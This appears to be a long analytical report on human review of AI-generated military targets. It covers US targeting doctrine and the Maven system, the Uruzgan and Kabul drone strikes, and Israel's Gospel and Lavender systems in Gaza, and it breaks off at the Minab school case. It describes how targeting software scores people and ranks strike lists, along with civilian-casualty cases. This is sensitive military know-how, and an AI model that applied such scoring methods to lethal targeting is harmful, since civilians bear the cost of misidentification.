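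Even strong aversion to machine advice might not keep the number of strikes down. In Shereshevsky's illustration, a traditional process finds 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system finds 50 in a day, or 18,250 in a year. If reviewers approved 90 percent of the traditional targets and only 30 percent of the machine's, they would approve 90 traditional targets and 5,475 machine-generated ones. He regards this growth in scale as a more profound risk than automation bias, though he notes that his argument for it is theoretical.

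All of these experiments also leave out omission errors. The cadet study and Horowitz and Kahn's experiment could not measure them because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. Holbrook and colleagues' robot always gave a verdict. The Australian researchers compared correct labels, wrong labels and no labels, but did not test whether a label on one object made trainees overlook another. The Israeli participants judged strikes that a person or a machine had already proposed. A reviewer who is suspicious of every target the software recommends could still miss a clinic next door because the software had not marked it.

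## How reviewing a target differs from validating a detection

Under US targeting procedure, staff planning a strike should record any protected sites they know of near the target, such as a clinic, and estimate how many civilians the weapon might harm. An analyst who validates a detection doesn't have to do either.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the procedure in detail in two public documents, *Target Development Standards* (2016) and *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018). The Pentagon may have revised some details since. The example here is an imaginary warehouse that may hold missile parts.

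### From a proposed target to an approved strike

Any command, military service or intelligence agency can propose the warehouse. The staff give it an identification number, an electronic folder and an entry in the target database, which is the authoritative record of sites and their military function.

The staff then establish what the building is for. A code in the database gives its main function, and a written statement covers the others. If one half stores missile parts and the other half stores flour, the statement should show that the building is dual-use. The staff start from the existing record, ask for new intelligence where that record is old or thin, and put drone video and field reports in the folder so that others can check their reasoning. They also choose a confidence level for each entry, which defaults to "Truth Cannot Be Judged" if they don't choose one.

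The CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency and NGA can then vet the folder. Each uses its own kind of intelligence to judge whether the description of the warehouse is accurate, then votes to agree, agree with comments, disagree, or abstain because it has no relevant information. If an agency doesn't reply, the staff must tell the commander and cannot count the missing reply as an abstention. Vetting is the step that most resembles an analyst's validation of a detection, but NGA casts only one of the four votes, and none of the agencies votes on whether to attack.

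Vetting isn't compulsory. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2018 doctrine, commanders should request it when there is a high risk that the staff have misjudged a target's function, or when the target may be dual-use. Vetting every target would overload the agencies. A vote against a target doesn't prevent the commander from attacking it.

Lawyers and operations officers then carry out what the Pentagon calls "target validation", which has little in common with validating a detection. A legal adviser assesses whether an attack would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement (orders on when troops may use force). A senior officer then decides whether the warehouse becomes a target. This happens once for the war plan and again before an attack, because a warehouse that was a lawful target in the plan could be sheltering refugees by the time the war starts.

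The staff also check the no-strike list, which covers places such as hospitals, schools and embassies, and estimate the civilian harm from each suitable weapon. If the estimate exceeds a set limit, the decision goes to the defense secretary or the president. But the estimate can include only people and buildings that somebody has found. Before vetting, the staff can meet the minimum requirement for this part of the folder by writing "none identified at this time". That entry would not show how thoroughly they had searched.

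Finally, a commander approves a ranked list of targets, with or without changes. The forces that carry out the strike must still confirm that they have the right target in the right place.

Staff handle a truck on the road through a faster process called dynamic targeting. They find the truck, fix its position, track it, decide whether and how to attack, strike, and assess the result. If the aircraft that finds the truck is also armed, several of these steps can happen almost at once. The legal checks and the harm estimate still apply, but equipment that is clearly military needs no vetting.

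The Maven Smart System can be used at almost any stage of targeting. Its map can prompt the first proposal. Commanders can use it to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance, according to the Arms Control Association. It can propose a strike, then go through the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. The Pentagon's AI chief said in September 2026 that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026).

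A reviewer using the software may therefore see a marked place on a map, its rank and a proposed strike. Officials' descriptions don't make clear whether the same screen also shows the vetting votes, the date of the last image or the words "none identified at this time".

Matthew Fecteau, an Army officer, defends the system in Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026). He argues that analysts still verify the intelligence, lawyers review it and commanders make the decision. Doctrine assigns these responsibilities, as he says, but it can't establish how closely each person checks. Fecteau himself warns that people may increasingly confirm the model's logic instead of challenging it.

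### Six differences

Even if the software labels the truck and the warehouse correctly, a reviewer has most of the work still to do.

| | Validating a detection | Reviewing a strike on a truck | Reviewing a strike on a warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What is this object? | Whose truck is it, what is in it, and may we attack it now? | What is the building used for today, who is inside, and may we attack it now? |
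| Raw evidence | The image, often with earlier ones | Live video, perhaps only briefly | A folder for the staff, a summary for the commander |
| Right answer | Usually exists | Exists for the cargo, not for how much civilian harm is acceptable | Exists for the contents, not for how much civilian harm is acceptable |
| Feedback after an error | A later image or a colleague's correction | Wreckage, if someone reaches it | Rubble, which may hide what the building was |
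| Time | Often enough to wait for another image | Until the truck reaches a town or disappears | Days or weeks, unless the campaign's pace cuts it short |
| Cost of a false positive | A wrong record | The deaths of the people in and around the truck | The deaths of everyone inside and perhaps next door |

Reviewing a target is most like validating a detection when a vehicle is unmistakably military. If an analyst has confirmed a missile launcher in open desert, miles from any civilians, the reviewer already has most of the information they need. An ordinary truck is harder to review because the label "truck" is correct whether it carries missile parts, furniture or a family.

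An image of the warehouse shows a roof, loading bays and perhaps some guards, all of which would look the same if the owner replaced the missile parts with flour. The staff may also have the wrong building, in which case accurate bombing doesn't help. In 1999, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had worked out the location of a Yugoslav arms agency wrongly. Databases that should have revealed the mistake still had the embassy at its old address. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) cites this bombing among other mistakes to show that errors persist despite large staffs and rigorous processes.

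An imagery analyst can also report doubt by calling an object a "possible" launcher and waiting for the next satellite pass. A commander can wait too, but can't express doubt in a strike, because it does the same damage whether the launcher is "possible" or confirmed.

In targeting, the staff condense each target folder into a short brief, and the commander normally gets a summary of the whole plan. The person with the most authority to reject a target may therefore see the least evidence. An imagery analyst, by contrast, usually has both the image and the authority to reject the label.

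Some questions in target review have right answers. Investigators might be able to find out, for example, whether a warehouse held missile parts. But reviewers must also judge whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Two conscientious lawyers could disagree about that, and no later photograph would prove either of them right. Nobody can calculate an error rate for this part of the review, so nobody can show that software has improved it, as they can for detection by measuring recall.

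Feedback often depends on someone reporting a mistake. The New York Times obtained the Pentagon's confidential assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties in the air war in the Middle East since 2014. In one case, US forces in Ramadi, Iraq, watched a man drag an "unknown heavy object" into what they took to be an Islamic State fighting position, and struck the building. A military review later found that the object was a child. Analysts could learn a great deal from such reviews, but only if they see them, and strikes that nobody reports may never be reviewed.

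Reviewers may have only minutes to assess the truck, but the warehouse will still be there tomorrow. Unless the enemy is about to move the missile parts, most of the time pressure in reviewing a building comes from how fast commanders want the campaign to go, and they can choose to slow it down.

False positives also do far more harm in targeting. In the earlier invented example, a careful reviewer let 20 false launchers onto a final list of 105. Later analysts can correct those entries if the list goes into an archive, but if it becomes a strike list, the people in the 20 wrongly identified vehicles may die.

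### What the law requires

The main treaty rules on targeting are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States hasn't ratified it but follows similar rules on many points. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that its targets are not civilian (quoted in Woodcock and Dorsey, *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, 2026). They must also choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimise civilian harm as far as feasible, and call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military.

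"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. A patrol under fire can do less checking than a staff planning next week's strikes, so the law requires less of the patrol.

The protocol also treats a person whose status is in doubt as a civilian (Article 50). In case of doubt, attackers must presume that a building normally used by civilians, such as a house or a school, is not in military use (Article 52). The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* long denied that customary law contained such a presumption, but a July 2023 revision requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Neither the protocol nor the manual expresses doubt as a percentage.

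Even a correct image label can't fulfill these duties. The score in "truck, 0.95" measures confidence that an object looks like a truck. A higher score doesn't reduce the legal doubt, which is about whether the truck belongs to the enemy's forces or serves them. The absence of a "person" label isn't evidence that nobody is there, because the software can't detect people under a roof and may miss people in the open. The duties also continue after the analyst has finished, because a bus could pull up beside the truck two minutes before the strike.

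Labels can still help people meet their duties. Software that marks people near a target gives the staff something more to check. It could also raise the legal standard, because a commander who can search last month's video of a site in seconds will find it harder to argue that the search wasn't feasible.

Woodcock and Dorsey fear the opposite. They argue that AI systems reduce the "friction" that gives people time to check, doubt and assess the law, and that fast campaigns may gradually change what counts as a feasible precaution or a reasonable mistake. Their concern is most convincing for planned strikes on buildings, where the attacker largely sets the pace, and less so for a launcher about to fire, where delay could also lead to civilian deaths.

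### What the speed claims measure

The best-known claim is that 20 people with Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. Vice Admiral Whitworth repeated it in May 2025, saying the 18th Airborne Corps had done this "recently". Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date it to 2022 and connect it to research by CSET and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which Probasco wrote up in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024). The many later articles that use the figure therefore probably repeat one comparison rather than confirm it.

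The corps improved a great deal. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that its first experiment with the software, in August 2020, "did not go especially well". But sensors, communications and weapons also changed between 2003 and 2022, so the software can't account for the whole difference.

Some of the labour AI saves is clerical, and removing it may not weaken human judgment. Planning a day's air sorties takes 72 hours, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that much of the data AI would need to speed up such work is in individual units' spreadsheets and slides.

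The figure of 1,000 decisions an hour is an ambition, which Whitworth called a "vision" of "high-quality decisions" in remarks quoted by Breaking Defense. Those decisions include dismissing targets, so a unit that dismissed 990 detections and chose ten targets in an hour would meet the goal. Woodcock and Dorsey describe the aim as generating up to 1,000 targets an hour, which is a much more alarming claim than Whitworth made. It is still unclear what would make a decision "high-quality" at that speed.

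Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports that US forces engaged about 5,000 targets in 96 hours of real strikes in Iran, and that Grok, an AI model from Elon Musk's company xAI, generated 2,000 of them. The reported 5,000 works out at about 52 targets an hour, and the total of 13,000 over the first 38 days works out at about 14 an hour.

The 2016 standards allow for a much slower pace. They give the agencies ten working days to vet a batch of about 20 targets, or 48 hours in urgent cases. At 20 per batch, 5,000 targets would fill 250 batches.

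This doesn't prove that anyone skipped a required check. Several batches can go through at once, military equipment needs no vetting, and the staff could have prepared many of the buildings years before the war. A target struck in the first hour may have had weeks of review, but that review could be long out of date. The standards have each command set a limit on the age of its intelligence. Once the intelligence on a target is older than that limit, the staff should remove the target from the list until it passes vetting and legal review again. How fast a force can safely strike from prepared lists therefore depends on how well it keeps them up to date, and the record for the school at Minab was years old.

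### Options that never reach the commander

In the discussion so far, the reviewer has at least had a target to accept or reject. Eli Talbert, an Army Reserve officer and data scientist, argues in *The Triage Trap* (2026) that the more serious loss may come earlier, when software determines which options a commander sees.

Suppose the software finds 300 possible targets and shows the commander the top 20, with the warehouse ranked third. The commander can question the choice of the warehouse, but can't compare it with number 21, a missile depot with no civilians nearby. The screen may also omit that the building might now store flour, or that the commander could watch it for another day. The commander could examine all 20 targets carefully and still miss the best course of action.

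Talbert distinguishes this from automation bias, in which people see the alternatives but give too much weight to the machine's choice. Warning a commander to be sceptical may help with automation bias, but it can't restore an option the software filtered out. Talbert proposes that military doctrine specify when software must show alternative targets, competing explanations and its own uncertainty, even if that takes longer.

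In one training exercise, for example, Talbert played on the enemy side. An AI system was monitoring a hotel's surveillance cameras when a man left by a side exit with his head down and in a simple disguise. The system gave that camera a low priority and ranked more confident matches from other cameras above it. An analyst rewound the footage and recognised the man's uneven walk only after another sensor suggested that he had left. The useful video was too far down the list, even though the software hadn't malfunctioned and nobody had wrongly accepted a match.

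Human staffs can also keep options from a commander. The staff of 2,000 in 2003 decided what their commander saw, and under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine a list may contain more targets than the force can attack, so planners draw a cutoff line across it. But when people sort the targets, someone has examined those below the line and may argue for one of them. When software ranks the targets for a staff of 20, it is more likely that no one has looked at a target below the line.

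Talbert supports the argument with reasoning and a few cases, but does not measure how often good options disappear this way. Organisers of an exercise could measure this by planting a better target just below the cut-off and counting how many staffs find it. The argument is a good reason to ask how a list was made, but it does not yet prove that software makes worse lists than people do.

### Uruzgan and Kabul

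Two American drone operations show how target review can fail even when AI isn't involved. In both, people watched live video for hours before the attack, so they had more time and more direct evidence than many reviewers of AI-generated targets are likely to get, judging by the speed figures.

On February 21, 2010, the crew of a Predator drone, working from a base in Nevada, spotted three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan. The vehicles were about seven miles from a team of US Special Forces and Afghan soldiers, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. drone crew blamed for deaths of Afghan civilians*. Intercepted messages described insurgents massing to attack the team, and the crew's reports led the team's commander to believe the convoy was bringing reinforcements.

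The crew searched the video for weapons. When the infrared camera showed a cold spot on each passenger's chest, the pilot suggested they were hiding weapons under their clothes, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*. The lack of a visible weapon became a reason for suspicion when it should have increased doubt.

Observers also spotted two children near the vehicles. But the crew led the ground commander to believe the vehicles held only armed insurgents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). Helicopters then fired on the convoy, killing up to 23 civilians and injuring 12, according to the US military's release on DVIDS, its news service.

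Major General Timothy McHale, who investigated for the Army, concluded that the crew had "ignored or downplayed" signs that the convoy was not an attacking force (The Spokesman-Review, *Probe rips drone crew in deaths*). He also blamed command posts for failing to give the ground commander proper analysis, although the commander had waited several hours before attacking. A separate Air Force investigation found that the crew's poor communication had allowed adolescents to be "transformed into military aged males" (Type Investigations, 2013).

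A study from Article 36 (2022), a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, offers a harsher explanation. It argues that those involved had already decided they wanted the strike and looked for ways to make it fit the rules, partly by identifying weapons and "military aged males". This explanation fits the pilot's remark about hidden weapons better than a simple breakdown in communication does. It also suggests that extra checks can fail if the people doing them treat them as obstacles.

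On August 29, 2021, US forces in Kabul were expecting another attack on the airport, where a suicide bomber had struck three days earlier. They followed a white Toyota Corolla for about eight hours. Its driver, Zemerai Ahmadi, worked for an American humanitarian organisation. Analysts wrongly concluded that a package in the car contained explosives, according to Truthout, which quotes the New York Times' account of a military investigation. When the car stopped in a compound, observers saw one man approach it and took him for an accomplice, according to the Pentagon. A missile hit at 4:53 p.m. It killed ten civilians, seven of them children, according to JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021).

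The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved, according to the Pentagon's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021). He found several errors, including a failure to notice a child just before the strike, but no criminal negligence. He had no reason to question the original intelligence about an attack. He told reporters that the mistake was probably in linking that intelligence to this particular house and car, according to Janes, a defence publisher. He recommended procedures against confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence that fits existing beliefs), better sharing of information during operations, and a review of how forces check for civilians.

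Analysts reported within minutes that the Kabul strike might have killed civilians, and within three hours they had assessed that at least three children were dead. The New York Times obtained their reports through a lawsuit and released them in 2023 as 66 redacted pages, according to JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023). This feedback did little at first to change the official account. Three days after the strike, General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, called it "righteous" and said that the military had applied "the same level of rigor" as in earlier years, Good Morning America reported. General Kenneth McKenzie, the commander of the region's forces, acknowledged the mistake on September 17 in a briefing published by U.S. Central Command (2021).

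An object detector could have labelled all four vehicles correctly without preventing either strike. The fatal errors concerned who was in or near the vehicles, and whether intelligence about a real threat referred to those vehicles. Imagery analysts also face the second problem, but they can't solve it by checking a label against an image, as they usually do. Software that combines intercepts and video on one map might expose a weak link between them or make it look established.

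The strikes also suggest that review was already flawed before AI arrived. Software that marked children reliably might have helped in Kabul, where the people watching failed to notice a child. It would have helped less in Uruzgan, where observers had already seen two children and the crew still led the commander to expect only armed men.

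## Human review of AI-generated targets in Gaza

In Gaza, Israeli intelligence officers reviewed targets that software had helped to find. Some say they spent only seconds on each one, whereas the crews who followed vehicles in Uruzgan and Kabul watched live video for hours. The dispute centres on two systems. Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other sites as targets. Lavender, by most accounts, scores people by how likely they are to belong to Hamas's military wing or to Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Most of the public evidence comes from anonymous soldiers, and the Israeli military (the IDF) rejects much of it.

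### How Gospel proposes buildings and sites

Gospel combines the results of hundreds of smaller prediction programs, according to a Washington Post investigation reprinted by the NZ Herald. The programs analyze intercepted communications, satellite images and social networks, and produce the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other military sites. Some of this is ordinary imagery work. One algorithm searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas fighters used to conceal digging for a buried rocket. An analyst can check any match it finds much as an NGA analyst checks a launcher detected by software.

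Other suggestions are harder to check. Human Rights Watch (2024) reports that Gospel also lists the family homes of suspected militants and "power targets", civilian structures that the IDF attacks to shock the population into pressuring Hamas. An image can confirm that a building is a house, but the reason for striking it may be a judgment about someone who lives there.

Aviv Kochavi, a former IDF chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day. Tal Mimran, a former IDF legal adviser, gives a lower rate in *Targeting Tomorrow*, published by AFCEA, an American military communications association. He says Gospel provides about 200 targets in seven to ten days, and that 20 to 30 officers would need about 300 days to produce as many. Neither man gives an error rate, but Mimran argues that tired human teams settle for weaker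 intelligence as a war goes on, while Gospel's 200th target is about as good as its first.

The IDF announced on November 2, 2023, that Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets. At Kochavi's rate, Gospel would have produced only about 2,700 between October 7 and then. Either Gospel had become much faster or the announcement included targets that people had already found.

### How Lavender scores people

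Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak published a legal and technical paper on Lavender in June 2026. In an interview, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), they say Lavender gives everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, using data such as phone locations, messages, payments, surveillance video and family ties.

The method, positive-unlabelled learning, starts with people the military already regards as militants. Everyone else is unlabelled, meaning nobody has established whether they are militants or civilians. The software searches for characteristics that the labelled militants share and scores the rest of the population by how closely they match. According to Human Rights Watch, officers set the score above which they can mark someone as a target.

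The Post's sources said that a person's score could rise because they shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant, appeared in Hamas files, or often changed their phone number or address. Appearing in a Hamas file could be strong evidence, but a change of address is weak evidence, especially after the IDF ordered more than a million people to leave northern Gaza in October 2023. A model trained on peacetime behaviour could misclassify displacement as evasion.

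Lavender's scores also depend on how its training data was labelled. That data included some civil defence workers, according to sources whose account Fortune (2024) summarised. If so, the software may have learned to give high scores to people who live and communicate like rescue workers.

| | Gospel | Lavender |
|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Satellite and drone images, intercepted communications, other intelligence | Phone data, contacts, chat groups, addresses, Hamas files |
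| What comes out | Suggested buildings and sites | A score for each person, according to the IDF's critics, or linked records about suspected militants, according to the IDF |
| What a reviewer can check in an image | Whether the object is there and what it looks like | At most, who the person is and where |
| What needs other evidence | Who uses the building, and for what | Whether the person belongs to an armed group |

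Membership of an armed group isn't visible in an image the way a launcher is. A photograph can show that a man is at home, and facial recognition can match him to a name, but neither shows that he is a fighter. Emelie Andersin argues in the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* that the technology can establish identity but not legal status. According to the Post's sources, soldiers compared live photographs of people in their homes with pictures of known Hamas members, and the matches seemed accurate, but some soldiers worried that nobody had confirmed the people were still active.

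If Lavender scored a man highly because he was in a chat group, seeing his name in the group adds no new evidence, so the reviewer needs a separate source, such as an informant's report. Before the war, IDF rules required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to validate a Lavender prediction, according to the Post.

Mistakes in identifying people are also hard to discover after a strike, because a body in a ruined apartment does not show whether the man belonged to Hamas.

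### The allegations about Lavender

The best-known allegations come from *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call based on six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. They said that the Lavender system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army knew it made "errors" in about 10 percent of cases. They also said that early in the war, officers did not have to check why Lavender had chosen someone or examine the raw intelligence. One source reported normally spending about 20 seconds on a target before authorizing a bombing, only to confirm that the person was male.

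If 10 percent of 37,000 names were wrong, 3,700 people would have been wrongly marked. Checking their sex would have removed few of them. If one in ten were women, for example, the check would have removed 370 names and left 3,330 wrongly marked men, about 9 percent of the remaining list.

But 3,700 isn't a count of people wrongly killed, because the IDF did not necessarily attack everyone Lavender marked. Fuller reviews may have removed some people, and others may have survived an attack. The 10 percent also depends on who counted as a militant. Andersin cites reports that the IDF broadened its definition of a "Hamas operative" to include police and civil defence workers. Under that definition, marking a police officer would not count as an error.

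The figure also leaves out everyone who died beside a correctly identified militant. Abraham's sources said that the IDF usually attacked people at home, often at night with their families present. Even if Lavender had made no errors, the strikes could still have killed thousands of civilians.

Another reason to be careful with the 10 percent error rate is that it implies Lavender correctly marked 33,300 militants. Michael Schmitt, an international lawyer at West Point, estimates in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) that Hamas's military wing had 30,000 to 40,000 members when the war began, and Islamic Jihad a few thousand more. Lavender would therefore have found roughly three-quarters of the fighters in Gaza, and perhaps nearly all of them. Years of surveillance and captured files might make that possible, but a wide definition of "militant"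 would produce the same figure more easily.

Fortune noted that it could not verify the anonymous accounts. Many later articles and legal analyses rely on the same six officers, so they add little independent confirmation. *NAZA*, a documentary that Abraham directed with Rachel Szor, draws on 24 anonymous military and intelligence personnel, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026). That group is much larger, but Abraham led both projects.

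### The Israeli reply and later reporting

The IDF told the Guardian in April 2024 that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed militants whom it could attack. It denied using any AI system to identify militants or predict who was one, and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

In a longer statement, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) says that an analyst considers Gospel's suggestion, checks the sources behind it and decides whether the site is a military target. An authorized intelligence officer must approve that finding. An operational commander then decides whether to attack, after an individual assessment of the expected civilian harm. The IDF also says that neither Gospel nor Lavender may be the only basis for identifying a target.

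The IDF's denial that any software predicts who is a militant is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 presentation by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division. He described a tool "for finding new terrorists" that rated people by their likely association with an armed group. Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or a tool using the same technology. The rest of the IDF's reply could accurately describe the rules even if some units worked differently.

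The Post's investigation, which drew on more than a dozen people, supports parts of both accounts. Analysts vetted recommendations from Gospel and Lavender, taking between three minutes and five hours, and a senior officer added the Gospel targets that passed to the target bank. But at the start of the war, the IDF reduced the human intelligence required to corroborate a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one. One soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating the prediction. Another person said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male. The 20-second review was therefore probably not universal, but it does not seem to have been limited to one officer.

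Schmitt argues that critics take the 20 seconds out of context because reviewing Lavender's output is only one of several steps. He adds that soldiers often trust their own judgment more than a machine's. He acknowledges he has no first-hand knowledge of how the IDF used either system. His argument works if someone at a later step checks the person's identity and membership again. A lawyer who assumes the target is a militant and assesses only the likely civilian deaths won't notice a misidentification.

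Later reviewers may also have known less than the analyst did. A former senior officer told the Post that intelligence reports for commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person. Without that information, a commander would have had little reason to be more sceptical of a machine's finding than of a person's. In *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, Noah Sylvia doubts that lawyers rigorously examined every strike, given how many there were.

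### Three explanations for weak review

The accounts of very brief reviews fit at least three explanations, which call for different remedies. Officers may have trusted the software too much (automation bias). Their orders may have required only a brief check. Or the IDF may have lowered its standard of proof and accepted weak evidence.

Some testimony suggests automation bias. One soldier quoted by the London Review of Books said, "I have much more trust in a statistical mechanism." Mimran warns of over-reliance when officers have to explain why they did not follow the system. In a November 2023 announcement, the IDF described the goal as a "complete match" between Gospel's recommendation and a person's identification, according to Defense Mirror's *The Truth About Israel’s “Gospel”*. A complete match could result from excellent software or from analysts who never disagree with it. However,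 Israeli personnel in the replica experiment were less willing to approve strikes proposed by software than by human officers.

The evidence that officers were following orders is more direct. Abraham's sources said that the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists. If the procedure is to confirm that the target is a man, an officer who does so in 20 seconds has followed it, whatever they think of the software. According to The Organization for World Peace, a source who worked on Gospel's targets also said that there was no time to examine each one closely and that superiors judged staff by how many they produced.

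That pressure came from the top of the government. In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, a strongly critical essay in +972 Magazine, Ben Daniel (2026) recounts an exchange reported by the Israeli newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth. About 48 hours into the war, the chief of staff told the cabinet that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. When he was told that the army did not have that many approved targets, he replied, "I don't care about targets."

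Staff shortages don't obviously explain the short reviews. According to the Post, the targeting centre had about 300 soldiers working around the clock. If 300 people had split the 37,000 names and spent half an hour on each name, each person would have needed about 62 hours. This estimate is rough, because not all of the soldiers were analysts and they also had Gospel's targets to review, but it suggests that the IDF could have checked the list more thoroughly if it had been willing to strike more slowly.

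Standards of proof also fell, if the reports of a broader definition of "operative" and a weaker rule on human sources are right. The limits on civilian harm, which apply even when the identification is certain, loosened as well. Mimran told the Post that in 2014 the IDF accepted one civilian death to kill a high-level militant. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli organisation that collects soldiers' testimony, put the figure in this war at about 15 for a low-level militant. The IDF maintains that it assesses each strike individually and complies with the law.

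Several experts therefore blame human policy more than deference to a machine. In +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch said of how the IDF used its systems, "Those are human decisions." Sylvia thinks hurried reviews probably came from a mix of automation bias, pressure for targets and fatigue, but blames any failure to distinguish civilians from militants solely on human choices.

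Permissive rules are a stronger explanation than automation bias. Automation bias can explain why an officer accepts a wrong name, but not why commanders would accept 15 civilian deaths to kill a correctly identified junior militant. The software still mattered, because without it officers would not have had thousands of names to approve in seconds each. Ben Daniel argues that the intention to kill on a large scale came first and that AI supplied the means. Automation bias may also have influenced the orders that subordinates followed, if senior officers authorized brief checks because they overestimated Lavender's accuracy.

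Better evidence could separate the explanations:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Automation bias | With the same evidence, time and rules, officers accept more wrong names from software than from a colleague |
| Orders | Review times fall just after a new instruction, and officers who check for longer face criticism |
| Lowered standards of proof | Names that officers would have rejected under the pre-war rules count as acceptable under the new ones |

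All three could be true at once, so investigators would need to compare units as well as dates. Sylvia notes that IDF procedures reportedly varied between sectors and commanders. If units that kept the two-source rule rejected many more wrong names than units using the same software without it, the rule would explain more than automation bias, the general tendency to trust machines. Automation bias would be the better explanation if officers with ample time and clear orders to investigate still approved the wrong names.

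These comparisons require dated orders, records of each review, the score thresholds and a fresh investigation of a sample of names to find out which were wrong. Only the IDF could supply most of this, and it has not opened its systems to outside examination.

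## The US strikes at Barisha in 2019 and Minab in 2026

Two American strikes are easier to reconstruct than most of the reviews in Gaza, because reporters have traced one to a particular detection and the other to a database entry. In Barisha, Syria, in 2019, software found a car that people had overlooked, and a commander ordered an attack on it. In Minab, Iran, in 2026, the target database still listed a school as part of a naval base, and missiles destroyed the school on the first day of the war.

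### A car near the Baghdadi raid

One night in October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State. About 300 metres away, a 35-year-old farm labourer named Barakat was riding home with two friends after a day's work at an olive press. The Americans had most of their surveillance trained on the compound. Maven's software detected the friends' vehicle, which human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed Barakat's friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

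Shabibi (2026) gives this account in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars, which records civilian casualties. Barakat described the attack to NPR in 2019, but Maven's part in it became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. The US military rejected Barakat's claim. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results.

The software correctly detected a vehicle, which prevented an omission error. But the label "vehicle" fits a car full of fighters coming to rescue their leader as well as it fits three labourers going home. To tell them apart, someone needed other evidence, such as video of where the car had come from, and needed it quickly because the raiding team might be in danger.

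The incident is weak evidence of automation bias. Shabibi doesn't say how long the commander had to decide, whether an analyst watched the car first, or whether there was another reason to think it was hostile. A commander who had spotted the car unaided might have made the same decision. The drone crew in Uruzgan made a similar mistake without AI.

Still, the car might well have driven past unnoticed if Maven had not found it. Software that finds more vehicles gives commanders more chances to misjudge who is in them. Suppose ten civilian cars pass a raid, and the commander wrongly attacks one in five of those detected. If people notice five cars, there will be one wrongful attack. If software finds all ten and the commander's judgment stays the same, there will be two, even though every detection was correct.

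The rejected claim also affects how errors are measured. If the military's records don't count the dead as civilians, the attack won't appear in any error rate based on confirmed mistakes, and nobody will use it to improve the procedure.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia after Maven

Shabibi uses Somalia to examine whether Maven made American strikes more or less dangerous to civilians overall, which the case of one car can't show. Maven arrived there in December 2017, and US special forces used it at Baledogle airbase with models trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Shabibi finds that civilian harm increased after Maven arrived, and finds no evidence that the software reduced it or made targeting more accurate. The Intercept published the same investigation under the title *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026).

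This is a reason to doubt that better detection must protect civilians, but it doesn't establish that Maven caused the increase, because American policy in Somalia changed in the same year. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump declared parts of the country an "area of active hostilities", which gave commanders more freedom to strike. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than Iraq, Syria or Afghanistan.

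Civilian deaths can also rise even as strikes become more accurate. In an invented example, 20 strikes kill 10 civilians before a change and 60 strikes kill 24 after it. Deaths more than double, but deaths per strike fall from 0.5 to 0.4. Even deaths per strike would be hard to interpret if looser rules led commanders to attack different kinds of target.

The best comparison would be between strikes that used Maven and similar strikes without it in the same months. Outsiders can't make this comparison because the number of strikes that Maven's algorithms supported is still classified.

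### How a school stayed in the target database

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, was on the same block as buildings belonging to the navy of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). The New York Times (2026) reported that the school's site was originally part of the navy's base. American databases continued to list the site as military for years after it was separated from the base.

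| Date | At the site | In American systems |
|---|---|---|
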